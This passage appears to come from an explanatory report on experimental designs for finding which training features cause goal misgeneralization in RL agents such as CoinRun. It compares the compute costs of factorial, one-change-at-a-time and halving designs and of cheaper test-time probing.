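Retraining quickly becomes more expensive when researchers don't know which feature of training caused a failure. Suppose they suspect k features, each with two settings. In CoinRun, for example, the coin could be fixed or scattered, the end wall present or absent, and the background plain or varied. Testing every combination takes 2ᵏ training setups, while changing one feature at a time takes k + 1, including the original. With 10 features, that is 1,024 setups compared with 11.

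The shorter design misses changes that only work together, as in the CoinRun setup that needed both a repaired reward and scattered coins. The table lists some designs in between and how much training each would take for CoinRun with five seeds per setup.

| Training setups for 10 features | Number | V100 GPU-hours | What the design can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original, and each change alone | 11 | 1,650 | Changes that work only together |
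| The same, plus all changes at once and all but one | 22 | 3,300 | Two separate pairs of changes, either of which would be enough |
| The original, each change alone and every pair | 56 | 8,400 | Remedies that need three or more changes |
| Every combination | 1,024 | 153,600 | Features that are not on the list |

The 22-setup design is informative for its size. If the fix requires both scattering the coins and repairing the reward, then neither change works alone, all ten changes together work, and leaving out either of those two brings the failure back. But the design misses the cause when either of two separate pairs of changes would fix the failure. In that case no single change works, and leaving out any one change doesn't bring the failure back, so every feature looks irrelevant.

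At Grok 4's scale, even the 11 setups with one seed each would cost about $9 billion at the rental price used above. Researchers could save money by changing half of the suspected features at once, seeing whether the failure disappears, and repeating the test on the half that contains the cause. For 16 features with a single cause, this takes four runs instead of 16. But the four runs have to happen one after another, which would take between 12 and 22 months if each took as long as GPT-4.5's training. A laboratory with enough chips could do all 16 at the same time. Halving also fails if the remedy needs two changes that are in different halves.

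Testing an existing agent takes much less compute than retraining, because the experimenter changes the features only at test time. To try all 1,024 combinations with 100 episodes each, a CoinRun agent would play 102,400 episodes of at most 1,000 steps. That is at most about half the steps in one training run, and none of the compute goes to learning. Langosco and colleagues needed just one extra test, with a permeable wall, to separate "move right" from "go to the wall". Where the combinations can be built, it makes sense to narrow down the agent's goal with these tests first, then retrain only for the few features that still look like plausible causes.
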